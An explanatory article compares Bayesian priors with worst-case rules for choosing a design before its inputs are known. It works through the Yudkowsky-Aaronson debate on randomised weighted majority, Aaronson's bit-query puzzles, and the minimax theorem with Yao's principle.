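# Priors and worst-case guarantees for systems whose inputs have not been observed

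## What is the choice, and why is it hard before a system is built?

Engineers and programmers often have to choose a design before anyone has used it. Several designs would do the job, each handles some inputs better than others, and there is no record of the inputs the finished system will receive. Bayesians advise the designer to adopt a *prior*, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any relevant data, and pick the design with the best expected performance under it. In worst-case analysis, the dominant approach in the theory of algorithms, the designer works out how badly each design could perform on any possible input and picks the one with the best guarantee. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have argued over the two approaches since the middle of the twentieth century, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up a version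 of the argument in 2008.

### Three rules for choosing

A *design* is any option open to the designer, such as a sorting algorithm, a scheduling policy or the control software for a valve, and D is the set of available designs. An *input* is whatever the system receives in use, and X is the set of inputs that the designer regards as possible. The *cost* c(d, x) is a number that measures how badly design d does on input x, for example in seconds of running time or money lost. The *input distribution* P gives the probability P(x) that the system in use will receive each possible input x.

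Some comparisons need no probabilities. If one design's cost is never higher than another's and is lower on some input, the first *dominates* the second, and decision theorists agree that nobody should pick the dominated one. This rarely settles the choice, because for almost any pair of algorithms, each will beat the other on some inputs, as Roughgarden observes in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on alternatives to worst-case analysis. To choose between them, the designer has to reduce each design's costs to a single number. Dominitz and Manski (2024) give the three most prominent ways to do this in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, and the formulas below are theirs with the letters changed.

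The rule of lowest average cost is

$$\min_{d \in D} \; \sum_{x \in X} P(x)\, c(d, x).$$

This rule chooses the design with the smallest expected cost, which is the sum, over all inputs, of the design's cost on each input times the probability of that input. When P is a prior, the chosen design is the *Bayes-optimal design* under that prior.

The rule of lowest worst-case cost, or *minimax rule*, is

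$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{x \in X} \; c(d, x).$$

Under the worst-case approach, the designer finds the largest loss each design could incur on any input, then chooses the design for which that loss is smallest. Economists who measure welfare instead of loss call the same idea maximin.

The remaining rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse a design did on an input than the best available design would have done on that same input. LaValle (2020), writing about decisions by robots, describes it as the cost you could have saved by acting differently, once you learn what nature did. The minimax-regret rule is

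$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{x \in X} \; \Big[\, c(d, x) - \min_{d' \in D} c(d', x) \,\Big],$$

so the designer takes the design whose largest regret is smallest.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the first two rules in the 1940s while founding what became statistical decision theory, and Leonard Savage proposed the regret version in 1951 in a review of Wald's book. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered a minimax solution generally reasonable when a prior "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Savage (1972) later counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day, in *Foundations of Statistics*. Computer scientists arrived at worst-case comparison through the analysis of algorithms, where they usually compare running times on inputs of a given size.

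Only the average-cost rule uses P. The two worst-case rules use X alone, which makes them look free of assumptions, but somebody still has to draw up X. Wald treated the set of possibilities as part of the statement of the problem, to be fixed before any calculation starts. A bound that holds over X lapses on any input that the designer left out. (Wald's own unknown was a probability distribution, where the formulas above have a single input. If every distribution over X is possible, the two versions agree, because the worst distribution for a design puts all its weight on that design's worst input.)

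### Two designs and one missing number

Suppose a designer is choosing between two designs. Design A has a loss of 10 on ordinary inputs and 1,000 on awkward ones. Design B has a loss of 20 on every input.

| | Ordinary input | Awkward input | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of A | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of B | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Regret of B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

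Let p be the share of awkward inputs. The average cost of A is 10(1 − p) + 1,000p = 10 + 990p, and the average cost of B is 20. A therefore has the lower average cost only if fewer than 1 in 99 inputs are awkward. The two worst-case rules, minimax and minimax regret, don't depend on p, and both lead to B. B's maximum cost is 20, compared with 1,000 for A, and its maximum regret is 10, compared with 980 for A.

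These answers apply when the designer must commit to one design. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) frames the basic problem in the same way, with no sample data and no way to randomise the choice. A designer who could randomise would reduce the largest expected regret from 10 to about 9.9 by choosing A with probability 1/99.

Sorting algorithms are a real example of this choice. As Roughgarden explains, InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list of n items that is already in order, but proportional to n² in general, while MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n either way. For a list of 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, InsertionSort takes roughly 1,000 steps if the list is in order and 1,000,000 in general, while MergeSort takes about 10,000. On those figures, InsertionSort is faster on average only if fewer than about 1 list in 111 takes the full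 1,000,000 steps.

The two worst-case rules agree in the table, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) remarks that they yield the same choice only in special cases, although people sometimes confuse them. If the flat cost of B rises from 20 to 990, the minimax rule still selects B, because 990 is less than 1,000. Minimax regret now selects A, because A's largest regret is 10, on an awkward input, while B's is 980, on an ordinary one. A designer who followed the minimax rule here would incur an extra cost of 980 on each ordinary input to save 10 on each awkward one.

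With the original numbers, the average-cost rule's choice depends entirely on p, and near the break-even point a small error in p can reverse it. A designer who puts p at 0.5 per cent expects A to cost 14.95 on average. If the true share is 1.5 per cent, A costs 24.85 and B would have been better. Wrongly choosing A can also lose far more than wrongly choosing B. If awkward inputs never occur, B costs 10 more per input than A, but if they make up a tenth of the total, A costs an average of 89 more per input than B.

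A designer who is uncertain about p can still calculate an average cost. If the designer thinks shares of zero and 2 per cent are equally likely, the mean is 1 per cent, which gives A an average cost of 19.90, slightly below B's. That answer is only as reliable as the assumption that the two shares are equally likely. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) attaches this condition to the Bayesian rule, which it calls potentially compelling "given a credible prior distribution". Much of the dispute is about what a designer should do without a credible prior.

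### Where the number could come from

The best evidence for p is a count of the inputs a system has received in actual use. Reliability engineers call the input distribution of a system in service its *operational profile*, and they can estimate it directly where they have logs. Shukla, Carrington and Strooper (2004) explain in *Systematic Operational Profile Development for Software Components* that if a component in a given state took one path three times and another seven times, the estimated probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Frequencies counted from records of use make up an *empirical distribution*.

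Counts can mislead. Shukla and his co-authors derived their example profile from five runs of a testing tool on existing textbook scripts, and they concede that those runs may not represent how people use the tool. Short records can also miss rare inputs. If 2 per cent of inputs are awkward and inputs arrive independently, a log of 100 inputs has about a 13 per cent chance of containing no awkward ones. A designer who trusted such a log would choose A, whose true average cost is 29.80.

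A designer who has no count of the system's own inputs may have records from something similar. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) mentions software with similar functions and market research as sources of rough estimates. An older textbook chapter on computer performance, *Proposed Systems*, describes an insurance company that was replacing its claims system. From administrative records, the analyst worked out that five of the many planned functions would account for more than 80 per cent of the transactions. This was possible before the new software had ever run because the company had been handling claims for years. The usefulness of such evidence depends on how closely the new use resembles the old.

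The quality of expert judgement varies with the subject. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, think engineers who know a physical plant well may be able to judge how often its control software will need each function. They are much less hopeful about systems that work closely with people, such as management information systems, where forecasts of use made before deployment are often wrong. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) lists discussions with stakeholders as one way to inform the distribution of test cases, along with development work and data from service.

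Finally, the designer can take p from a formal rule that requires no facts about users, such as equal probability for every case. Statisticians call this an *ignorance prior*. In the example, equal probability makes p one half and the average cost of A 505, so B is much better on average. But p is one half only because the table has two categories of input. LaValle, in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, allows that one can assign equal probabilities without data but calls conclusions drawn from them dangerous.

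### Why an unbuilt system has no counts

A new system has no users before release, so its designer has no usage to measure. *Proposed Systems* contrasts this with studying a running system, where the analyst has measurements, and studying a planned upgrade, where the analyst can at least experiment on the current version. For a new system, the chapter recommends that the intended users describe how they expect to use it, and that the performance analysts build their model on that description.

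Determining a system's operational profile takes substantial work even when a previous version exists. Strigini and Littlewood report that John Musa, a reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, found it to be the largest cost of applying reliability methods to a telephone system. He estimated that this work takes about two person-months for an average project, with ten developers and 100,000 lines of code written over 18 months.

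A component raises a further difficulty because other people may use it in systems its author never considered. A programming language's default sorting routine is used in both payroll software and games, and its author cannot survey the users of programs that have not been written yet. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a reused module's reliability history applies to a new system only if the new system calls on the module with the same frequencies as the old ones did. Suppose A has served for years in a product where 1 in 1,000 inputs were awkward, at an average cost of 10.99. In a new product where 1 in 10 inputs are awkward, the average cost of the same code is 109.

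People also change what they submit once the system exists. Strigini and Littlewood note that users exploit new functions in unforeseen ways, and that adding a feature can alter how often people use the old ones. The input distribution then depends partly on the design. LaValle therefore replaces P(x) with P(x | d), the probability of input x given that design d is in use, and estimating it takes many observations for each possible d. In the example, if A is quick on ordinary jobs, people may start sending it jobs they used to do by hand, including awkward ones. The share of awkward inputs under A could then differ from the share under B, and a log collected from B would give the wrong figure for judging A.

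There may not be a single distribution to find. A word processor has as many operational profiles as it has kinds of user, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that a profile for the "average" user may describe nobody. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that answer questions in text. In one evaluation it cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2 per cent on another. A user whose work resembled the first set nine times in ten and the second set otherwise would see an average score of about 87 per cent, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59 per cent. The evaluation's reliability estimate changed substantially with the mix it assumed, but its mixes were illustrative and nobody had measured them.

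### Having a guarantee and optimising for the worst case

A *worst-case guarantee* is a proven statement that a particular design's loss is at most K on every allowed input. It is true however the designer chose the design. The minimax rule, by contrast, is a method of choosing, in which the designer takes the available design with the smallest K. People on both sides of the dispute sometimes argue as if wanting a guarantee committed them to the minimax rule.

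Choosing a design by a prior does not rule out a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the example includes a third design, M, which costs 12 on ordinary inputs and 100 on awkward ones. A designer whose prior puts awkward inputs at 1 in 200 will calculate average costs of 14.95 for A, 12.44 for M and 20 for B, and will choose M. The prior may be badly wrong, in which case the average of 12.44 is wrong too, but M's cost still cannot exceed 100, because the proof of that ceiling does not use probabilities. A designer using the minimax rule would still choose B, whose ceiling is 20. A also has a guarantee, of 1,000, though that may be too high to be useful to the people who depend on it.

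The designer had to establish the ceiling separately, though, because the prior did not supply it. For a complicated system, that can be much harder than reading two numbers from a table. The minimax rule also does not ensure that the best available ceiling is low enough. If the users can tolerate a cost of 150, both M and B are acceptable, and the designer may choose between them on average cost. If they can tolerate only 15, none of the three designs is acceptable, but the minimax rule still selects B.

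## What did Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree about?

Yudkowsky and Aaronson's disagreement about priors began with the question of whether an algorithm can do better by making some of its choices at random. On 12 November 2008 Yudkowsky published *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, an essay about a machine-learning method that has a better provable guarantee when it uses random numbers. He thought the improvement came from a peculiarity of worst-case analysis. Aaronson defended the standard view in the comments. They disagreed about whether a programmer usually knows enough about the inputs to work from a probability distribution, but neither disputed the other's mathematics.

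### Two bounds for one algorithm

The weighted majority algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n sources, called *experts*, which may be people or other programs. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) uses the example of a stock. Each morning, every expert predicts whether the price will go up or down, then the algorithm makes its own prediction, and in the evening it receives the result. With no assumptions about the experts or the price, no algorithm can guarantee a low number of mistakes, so the aim is to do nearly as well as the expert that turns out to have made the fewest.

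Every expert starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the algorithm adds up the weights of the experts who chose each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. After learning the correct answer, it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let M be the number of mistakes the algorithm makes, m the number the best expert makes, and W the total weight at the end. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, experts with at least half of the weight were wrong too, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at n, so after M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)^M. It also cannot be less than the best expert's own weight, which is (1/2)^m. Therefore

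$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le W \le n\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M,$$

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$M \le \frac{m + \log_2 n}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

The randomised version keeps the same weights but gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If three quarters of the weight is on "up", it predicts "up" with probability 75 per cent. Let F_i be the share of the weight on the wrong answer in round i. The algorithm then errs in that round with probability F_i, so its expected number of mistakes, E[M], is the sum of the F_i. Halving the weights of the wrong experts multiplies the total weight by 1 − F_i/2. The final total is n times the product of these factors, and it still cannot be less than (1/2)^m. Taking natural logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x,

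$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \;\le\; -\sum_i \ln\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}F_i\right) \;\le\; \ln n + m \ln 2,$$

which gives

$$E[M] \le 2m\ln 2 + 2\ln n \approx 1.39\,m + 2\ln n.$$

Since 2 ln n is about 1.39 log₂ n, the two bounds differ only in their constant factor, which is 2.41 in the first and about 1.39 in the second. If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 20 mistakes, the unrandomised algorithm makes at most 57 mistakes and the randomised one makes at most about 33 on average.

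Yudkowsky took both proofs from *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, where Blum explains the gain by saying that randomising "dilutes the worst case". The unrandomised algorithm does worst when slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer, because it is then certain to err and the total weight falls by only a quarter. The randomised version has nearly an even chance of being right in the same round. Multiplying the weights of wrong experts by 3/4 instead of 1/2 improves the bound for long runs, to at most 1.15m + 4 ln n expected mistakes. Moving this factor closer to 1 brings the multiplier of m arbitrarily close to 1 but increases the second term.

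### Yudkowsky's objection

The randomised version looks wasteful. Suppose a deck is 70 per cent blue cards and 30 per cent red, in random order. Someone who always bets on blue is right 70 per cent of the time, while someone who bets on blue 70 per cent of the time and on red otherwise is right only 58 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky saw the same behaviour in an algorithm that sometimes gives the answer with less total weight. He also ruled out the idea that randomising helps the algorithm explore, because both versions receive the same feedback and end up with the same weights whatever they predict.

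Yudkowsky explained the randomised algorithm's better bound by looking at what the proofs have to cover. A bound that holds for every sequence of results holds for the worst one, so it must hold even if an *adversary* picks the results. An adversary is an imagined opponent who knows the algorithm and chooses its input, but cannot see the random bits it generates. The adversary can work out the unrandomised algorithm's next prediction and make it wrong, but can only guess at the randomised algorithm's. Yudkowsky proposed giving the adversary a copy of the random bits too. The randomised algorithm would make the same predictions, but its better bound would no longer hold. He concluded that the algorithm had a better bound because the analysis hid the random bits from the adversary, not because it made better predictions.

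Yudkowsky accepted the use of randomness against a real opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent can predict every fixed strategy should choose at random, and cryptographers have good reason to want unpredictable numbers. He objected to applying this reasoning to inputs that nobody is choosing in order to do harm.

Yudkowsky also argued that a smaller upper bound does not show better performance. If one algorithm provably makes at most 1,000 mistakes and another at most 100, somebody may later prove that the first makes at most 90, and in practice both may make 8. His logic is correct, but better proofs could not close the gap between the unrandomised and randomised algorithms in this case. The study notes *Randomized Weighted Majority Algorithm* give a short argument with two experts, one who always predicts 0 and one who always predicts 1. An adversary who knows an unrandomised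 algorithm can make it wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is right each time, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes. Over 1,000 rounds, any unrandomised algorithm can therefore be wrong 1,000 times when the best expert is wrong at most 500 times. The randomised version's expected number of mistakes on any such sequence is at most 695. So randomising improves the worst case, though this does not settle whether the worst case is a sensible basis for choosing an algorithm.

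### Which version does better on ordinary data?

Yudkowsky drew a testable prediction from his argument. On real problems, where the environment is usually not an adversary, the unrandomised algorithm should make fewer mistakes than the randomised one, provided some of the experts are right more than half the time.

The two versions always hold the same weights, so one can compare them round by round. Suppose 70 per cent of the weight is on one answer. If that answer is right, the unrandomised algorithm makes no mistake and the randomised one makes 0.3 of a mistake on average. If it is wrong, the figures are 1 and 0.7. The difference is 0.3 either way, which is the minority's share of the weight. So the unrandomised version makes fewer mistakes on average if the weighted majority is right more often than wrong, with closely divided rounds counting for more.

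That condition is mild, but having one good expert does not ensure it. In *Online Learning with Experts*, Sauerwald (2022) works through a classroom example with ten rounds and three experts, the best of whom makes 3 mistakes. The unrandomised algorithm makes 5. With the same weights, the randomised version would make about 4.5 on average, because the majority is wrong in half of the rounds and the vote is close in several of those. Sauerwald warns that the example is too small to support conclusions.

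One commenter, Richard, tested the prediction with a few simulations and reported, without publishing figures, that the randomised algorithm did worse on average. His experts made errors independently of one another and from round to round, which favours a majority vote. If three independent experts are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one picked at random. His result therefore supports the prediction for independent experts but is weak evidence about experts who share the same blind spots. He also found that both versions did far better than their upper bounds, but rather worse than a rule that weights each expert by its known accuracy.

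The bounds can be too loose to use. A commenter in *Seq Rerun The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a later discussion of the essay, considered one expert who is right 59 per cent of the time and another who always says the opposite. Over 100 rounds the better expert makes 41 mistakes, so the unrandomised bound is 2.41 × (41 + 1), or about 101 mistakes in 100 predictions. The randomised bound is about 58 mistakes, which does rule out some outcomes.

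### Aaronson's puzzle

Aaronson replied with problems in which an algorithm has to answer a question about a string of n bits by looking at as few of them as possible. In the first, either a third or two thirds of the bits are ones, and the algorithm has to say which. An algorithm that makes no random choices may have to look at 2n/3 + 1 bits to be sure. A modest random sample gives the right answer with high probability, however long the string is.

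In 2014, a commenter worked out the smallest version of this problem, with three bits, in *Can noise have power*, a thread that reopened the debate. Suppose the algorithm may look at one bit, and guesses that the string has two ones if it sees a 1 and only one if it sees a 0. If it always looks at the first bit, an adversary can arrange the bits so that it is always wrong. If it picks the position at random, it is right two times in three on every possible string.

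Don Geddis, another participant in the 2008 thread, objected that Aaronson was comparing a procedure that is always right with one that is only probably right. One answer is to hold both to the same standard, such as being right with probability at least 2/3 on every string. A fixed procedure gives the same answer every time it runs on a given string, so its probability of being right on that string is either 0 or 1, and it meets the standard only if it is right on every string. Aaronson instead offered a new puzzle in which both procedures are certain to be right.

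In this problem, exactly a quarter of the n bits are ones, all in the same half of the string, and the algorithm must determine which half. It can answer as soon as it finds a one. Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, 250 of which are ones. Each half has room for 250 zeros as well as the 250 ones, so an adversary who knows a fixed procedure can put zeros in the first 250 positions it checks. A fixed procedure may therefore need 251 checks, or n/4 + 1 in general. An algorithm that checks random positions finds a one with probability 1/4 each time, so it needs about 4 checks on average for every allowed string of any length. (Aaronson first gave the average as 2, and another commenter corrected him.) The chance that it needs more than 20 checks is about 0.3 per cent.

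### Averages and maxima in different orders

Many of the commenters then argued at cross purposes. Geddis and another reader, Silas, accused Aaronson of holding the fixed procedure to its maximum while allowing the randomised one its average. A commenter called Peter suggested treating the string and the random bits as two separate inputs to the algorithm. Let t(x, r) be the number of looks the algorithm takes on string x with random bits r. When Aaronson spoke of the worst case, he meant

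$$\max_x \; E_r\,[\,t(x, r)\,],$$

the average over the random bits for the least convenient string. His critics were thinking of

$$\max_x \; \max_r \; t(x, r),$$

in which the string and the random bits are both as unhelpful as possible.

A participant in *Can noise have power* counted six such measures, since one can average or take the maximum over each of the two inputs, in either order. The table gives them for a 1,000-bit string and an algorithm that checks positions in random order, without repeats, until it finds a one or more than 250 zeros in the same half. Averages over strings treat every allowed string as equally likely.

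| Measure | Looks needed |
|---|---|
| Average over strings and random bits | about 4 |
| Average over random bits, for the worst string | about 4 |
| Average over random bits, when the adversary sees the bits before picking the string | about 490 |
| Average over strings, for the worst random bits | about 127 |
| Average over strings, with the worst random bits for each string | 501 |
| Worst string and worst random bits together | 501 |

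Random looking takes 4 looks by the second measure and 501 by the last, while the best fixed procedure takes 251 by both. Both comparisons are correct, but the last depends on a long run of bad luck that is extremely improbable if nobody has tampered with the bits. Geddis proposed a test in which the algorithm's author is shot if it ever gives a wrong answer, and asked whether anyone would trust random looking with fewer than n/4 + 1 looks allowed. A commenter named John accepted, on condition that the string was long enough to allow him 1,000 looks. His chance of missing on every look would be 0.75 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 10^125.

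Yudkowsky described the third measure when he gave the adversary a copy of the random bits. Peter thought he meant the last measure by "worst case", but when the subject came up again in 2014, Yudkowsky denied proposing a new definition. He accepted the standard one and objected that its name misleads people. In the original thread he had suggested replacing "in the worst case" with a description of an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that theorists assume such an opponent and called their subject "mathematicized paranoia". He said that they assume it because they don't presume to know the input distribution, and that nobody believes the opponent exists. He also pointed out that an algorithm can hide its random bits by generating them after the input has arrived.

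### What a known distribution settles

Both men accepted that randomising never lowers the average cost when the input distribution is fixed. A randomised algorithm amounts to a lottery over fixed algorithms, one for each possible string of random bits r. Let q(r) be the probability of r, and let C(r) be the average cost, under the input distribution, of the fixed algorithm that uses r. The randomised algorithm's average cost is then

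$$\sum_r q(r)\,C(r) \;\ge\; \min_r C(r),$$

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest of the numbers that go into it. At least one of the fixed algorithms does as well as the lottery. Yudkowsky quoted a reader's version of this argument in his essay, and Aaronson stated it himself in his first comment, where he attributed it to convexity.

The puzzle shows the argument at work. If every allowed string is equally likely, a fixed procedure that looks at the left and right halves in turn needs about 3.5 looks on average, slightly fewer than the 4 that random looks take. It gains because alternating spreads the looks evenly, which random choice does only roughly. But an adversary who knows the order can make this procedure take 501 looks. (Random looks are not quite the best randomised method either.)

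The argument proves that a good fixed algorithm exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. A commenter in *Can noise have power* stressed that, for many randomised algorithms, mathematicians can prove that some single string of bits would work for all inputs of a given size but know of no efficient way to compute it. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this in *Worse Than Random*, the post before his essay. He held that anyone who knows why a fixed algorithm does badly should be able to use that knowledge to build a better fixed one, except where using it would take more computing than it saves.

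Yudkowsky's example was a lock with 160,000 combinations. A thief who tries a random combination each time needs 160,000 attempts on average, because some attempts repeat earlier failures. A thief who works through a list of the combinations in order never needs more than 160,000, and needs about 80,000 on average if all combinations are equally likely. But an owner who knew the order could set the lock to the last combination, and the thief would then have to shuffle the list first to get the average back to about 80,000. Yudkowsky's advice to stop repeating failed attempts holds either way, and the value of shuffling depends on whether the owner could predict the thief's order.

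### P versus BPP

Several commenters thought the argument came down to the famous open problem of whether P and BPP, two classes of yes-or-no questions, are the same. A question is in P if some fixed algorithm answers it correctly on every input in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A question is in BPP if some randomised algorithm runs in polynomial time and answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as anyone wants. Every question in P is also in BPP, and most computer scientists conjecture that the two classes are the same, though Aaronson said in 2008 that nobody seemed close to proving it.

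The conjecture is linked to *pseudorandom generators*, fixed procedures that turn a short starting value into a long sequence that looks random. Aaronson cited Impagliazzo and Wigderson's result that P equals BPP if certain problems require exponentially large circuits, as they seem to. In that case, there are generators good enough to replace the random bits in any BPP algorithm.

A proof that the classes are equal would favour Yudkowsky in one respect, because it would show that no yes-or-no question needs randomness to be solvable in polynomial time. But the fixed algorithm that replaces a randomized one could still be slower by a polynomial factor, which may be the difference between a minute and a year. The proof also would not affect the puzzle, where the gap between 4 looks and n/4 + 1 is already proven. The puzzle is consistent with the conjecture because a fixed procedure can solve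 it in polynomial time by reading the whole string. Both classes require good performance on every input and involve no input distribution, so whether they are equal has no bearing on whether a designer should adopt a prior.

Most programs that use "random" numbers get them from pseudorandom generators. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view. A program with a pseudorandom generator is a fixed algorithm, so its success cannot come from true randomness. He attributed that success to avoiding choices that are predictably bad. One reader of his later essay replied that when programmers call a choice random, they mean only that ordinary inputs cannot exploit it.

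Even that is an assumption about the inputs, and it can fail. *Can noise have power* mentions a rock-paper-scissors contest between programs in which one entry worked out the state of the random number generator and used it to beat the next throw. Aaronson noted that poor generators had also caused strange results where there was no opponent, in simulations and in hashing, which stores data at scrambled addresses.

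### "An enormous 'once'"

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that "once you know what your probability distribution is", you should work relative to it and stop assuming the worst. Aaronson, who had worked as a programmer, replied that this was "an enormous 'once.'" He said that someone writing a program normally has only a very vague idea what a typical input will be, but wants the program to work anyway. If an algorithm can solve the problem without any assumption about the distribution, he saw no reason to risk making one.

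Yudkowsky expected that an environment that cannot safely be treated as random probably has enough structure to be worth studying and exploiting, though he didn't claim that finding the distribution was easy. He said this expectation came from his general theory and that he had no career experience to back it up. Aaronson also liked to remove randomness from algorithms where he could, but he considered this hard work that sometimes fails. He was unwilling to treat his uncertainty about the world's inputs like random bits he had generated himself.

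Readers on both sides brought up Quicksort, a sorting method that picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, every split removes just one item, and a list of 1,000 takes about 500,000 comparisons. Lists that are already in order are common, and nobody produces them to slow down a sorting routine, so bad cases can arise without an adversary. (Some commenters made the point more general by arguing that an algorithm's worst inputs are often simple to describe and therefore not so unlikely.)

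A programmer who knows this can follow Yudkowsky's advice and pick the middle item, which splits an ordered list in half, but that deals only with the pattern the programmer had in mind. Picking an item at random brings the average down to about 11,000 comparisons for every list of 1,000 different items, including lists with patterns the programmer never thought of.

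## When do a prior and a worst-case rule recommend the same design?

A designer who averages over a prior and one who guards against the worst input sometimes choose the same design. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in 1928, explains why. If there are finitely many designs and inputs, and the designer may choose at random, then there is a prior under which the lowest possible average loss equals the best possible worst-case guarantee. Statisticians and computer scientists later derived their own versions, and people still disagree about what these imply for a designer who has no prior.

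### A game with two inputs

Suppose a program has to find a target in a row of data. Scanning from the left takes 1 step if the target is on the left and 9 steps if it is on the right. Scanning from the right swaps these two numbers.

| | Target on left | Target on right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from left | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Scan from right | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |

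A program that always scans from the same side can cost 9. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the side, its expected cost is 5 wherever the target is. A biased coin has a higher worst-case expected cost. If the program scans from the left with probability q, its expected cost is 9 − 8q for a target on the left and 1 + 8q for a target on the right, and the larger of these is smallest when q is 1/2.

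A designer with a prior compares average losses instead. If the target is on the left with probability p, scanning from the left has an average loss of 9 − 8p, and scanning from the right has an average loss of 1 + 8p. When p is 0.9, the designer scans from the left, with an average loss of 1.8. The *least favourable prior*, the one under which the Bayes-optimal design has the highest expected loss, is p = 1/2, where both scans average 5.

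Both calculations end at 5, and the minimax theorem guarantees that they always meet. Let q(d) be the probability with which the designer picks design d, and p(x) the prior probability of input x. Then

$$\min_{q} \max_{x} \sum_{d} q(d)\,c(d,x) \;=\; \max_{p} \min_{d} \sum_{x} p(x)\,c(d,x).$$

The left side is the best guarantee a designer can get by randomising, and the right side is the expected loss of the Bayes-optimal design under the least favourable prior. The left side cannot be smaller, because the loss on the worst input is at least the average loss under any prior, and for a fixed prior, randomising over designs never gives a lower average loss than the best single design. Von Neumann proved that some prior makes the two sides equal.

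However, equal costs do not make the recommendations identical. Under the 50/50 prior, always scanning from the left has the same expected cost of 5 as tossing the coin, so a Bayesian has no reason to prefer either. Only the coin toss keeps the expected cost at 5 if the prior is wrong. In general, a minimax design is always among the Bayes-optimal designs under a least favourable prior, but other designs with the same average cost under that prior may have a much higher worst-case expected cost.

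### Yao's principle

In *Probabilistic computations*, Yao (1977) applied the theorem to algorithms. A randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over fixed algorithms, so it corresponds to the designer's mixture q, and the input distribution corresponds to p. The result, *Yao's principle*, is that the expected running time of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the average running time of the best fixed algorithm under the hardest input distribution.

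Theorists often use a prior only to find a limit on worst-case guarantees. They choose any input distribution and work out the lowest average number of steps that a deterministic algorithm can take under it. No randomised algorithm can guarantee a lower expected number on every input. For example, if all orders of 1,000 different items are equally likely, a deterministic sorting method that compares items in pairs needs at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, comparisons on average. So no randomised method that sorts by comparing pairs can average fewer than 8,530 on every list. Quicksort with randomly chosen pivots averages about 11,000 on every such list, which is within 30 per cent of the best possible guarantee.

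Theorists who avoid assuming an input distribution when they choose an algorithm are still willing to use one to prove what no algorithm can do, because the distribution in such a proof need not resemble the inputs the system will receive.

### The exact solution of the bit puzzle

Yao's principle also settles the puzzle from the debate between Yudkowsky and Aaronson. In the puzzle, exactly a quarter of n bits are ones, all in the same half, and an algorithm must find out which half. Looking at random positions takes about 4 looks on average for every string, and it remains to show how much better any algorithm could do.

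Begin with a prior that makes every valid string equally likely. In the half that contains the ones, half of the positions are ones. If n is large, each look there finds a one with probability very close to 1/2, whatever earlier looks found, and looks in the other half find nothing. Until it finds a one, the algorithm has seen only zeros, so it has nothing to react to, and a fixed algorithm amounts to a fixed order of positions. After a looks in the left half and b in the right, the probability that it has found nothing is

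$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b}.$$

For a given total of t = a + b looks, the chance of still searching is smallest when a and b are equal or differ by one. An algorithm that alternates between the halves keeps them that close at every stage, so no other fixed order has a smaller chance of still searching after t looks, for any t. The table compares alternation with two alternatives.

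| Looks taken | Still searching: alternate halves | Still searching: random positions | Still searching: left half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.237 | 0.516 |

The expected number of looks is the sum of the chances of still searching after 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the alternating order, that is

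$$1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{16} + \cdots = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) + \left(\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \cdots\right) = 2 + \tfrac{3}{2} = 3.5.$$

A reader of *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* proposed alternating between the halves and guessed that this would match random looks on average. It actually averages half a look fewer. By Yao's principle, every randomised algorithm averages at least 3.5 looks on some string.

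One algorithm achieves exactly that. It tosses a coin to decide which half to start in, then alternates between the halves, each time looking at a random unchecked position. On any string, it needs 2 looks on average in the half that contains the ones. If it starts in that half, those looks are its first, third, fifth and so on, and the average total is 3. If it starts in the other half, the average total is 4. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the average is 3.5 for every string.

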